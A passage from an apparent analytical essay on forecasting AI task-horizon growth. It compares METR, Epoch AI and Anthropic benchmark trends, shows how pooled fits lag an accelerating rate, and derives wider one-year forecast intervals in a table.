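The benchmark gain may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, a caveat from METR that Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The earlier pace may also have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one even if the recent pace were ordinary. But the benchmarks could also understate the gain. METR's summary, translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months and that AECI has at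 times understated growth in real-world impact. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, however, show much slower growth at 80% success than the benchmarks do.

Epoch AI's public index has risen more steadily. Its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch gives 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024. The recent rate is about 1.1 times the longer-term rate, but the longer period includes the recent year, so this comparison understates any change.

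The two indices can both be right. Epoch's line follows the best public model from any developer, so a company that starts behind and catches up will improve faster than the line does. Anthropic's recent scores are also raised by unreleased models, which Epoch's don't include. METR suggests the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may also exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. For forecasts of the public frontier, the ratio of 1.4 and Epoch's steady line deserve more weight than the 1.9.

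The choice has a large effect over a year. Suppose horizons doubled every 4 months at the old pace and index points convert to doublings at a constant rate. Horizons would then grow 8-fold in a year at the old pace, 18-fold at 1.4 times that pace and 52-fold at 1.9 times.

### Why pooling past rates doesn't catch a change

Pooling reduces errors that differ between studies. If progress speeds up, studies of the same past years all miss it together.

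Suppose the rate rises steadily by c doublings a year, every year. A straight line fitted to the past L years of evenly spaced models has the slope that was correct at the middle of that period, L/2 years ago. The average rate over the coming year is the one due half a year from now. The forecast therefore falls short by

c × (L + 1) / 2

doublings over the year. If the rate climbed from 2 to 4 doublings a year during the past two years, c is 1 and L is 2. The fitted line gives 3 doublings for the coming year, the true number is 4.5, and the predicted horizon is too short by a factor of 2.8.

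Ten such studies would all give about 3. Their agreement would push the estimate of τ towards zero and narrow the pooled interval around the wrong number. A shorter period reduces the lag but makes the slope much noisier. When progress slows, c is negative and the same formula describes a forecast that is too fast.

A curve that assumes acceleration would remove the lag if the acceleration continued, but there is little evidence that it will. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

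### How wide a one-year forecast should be

An allowance for a change of pace in the coming year can be based on two possible changes since early 2023. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold increase in April 2024, and METR found one of 1.4-fold (all developers) or 1.9-fold (Anthropic) in October 2025. If the pace drifts at random, the typical yearly change can be estimated by adding the squared natural logarithms of the two changes, dividing by 3.7 years and taking the square root. The result is 0.4 log units with the 1.4-fold figure and 0.5 with the 1.9-fold figure.

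The estimate of 0.4 rests on only two changes. The first may partly be a false alarm, which would make the estimate too high, and the calculation ignores any smaller changes that nobody noticed. It is still far better than zero, the value a forecaster assumes by using a pooled interval unchanged.

The allowance combines with the pooled standard error s as √(s² + 0.4²). The table applies it to three estimates from earlier calculations.

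| Estimate | Standard error | Interval for the past rate, in days | Interval for the coming year, in days | Times wider, on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three studies, common effect | 0.06 | 116–146 | 59–287 | 7.0 |
| METR's software trend since 2023, with all known errors | 0.17 | 94–183 | 56–307 | 2.6 |
| Three studies, half-normal prior with scale 0.5 | 0.30 | 73–233 | 49–345 | 1.7 |

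A forecaster who allows for a change of pace has to widen the interval around the most precise-looking estimate the most, and the three intervals for the coming year end up similar. Extra precision about the past rate therefore adds little to the forecast.

A forecast of the next measured horizon needs a still wider interval, because individual models scatter around the trend. At a 4-month doubling time with a standard error of 0.17, horizons should double three times in a year. The errors, in doublings, are about 0.5 from the estimated rate, 1.2 from a change of pace and 0.66 from scatter, or 1.5 combined. The resulting 95% interval runs from almost no growth to nearly 60-fold growth. With only the error in the rate, it would run from 4-fold to 16-fold.

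The same allowance applied to METR's 2025 trend would have been slightly too narrow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and the 207-day doubling time, it gives an interval of 52 minutes to 11.6 hours for the day Opus 4.6 came out, and METR measured 12 hours for that model.
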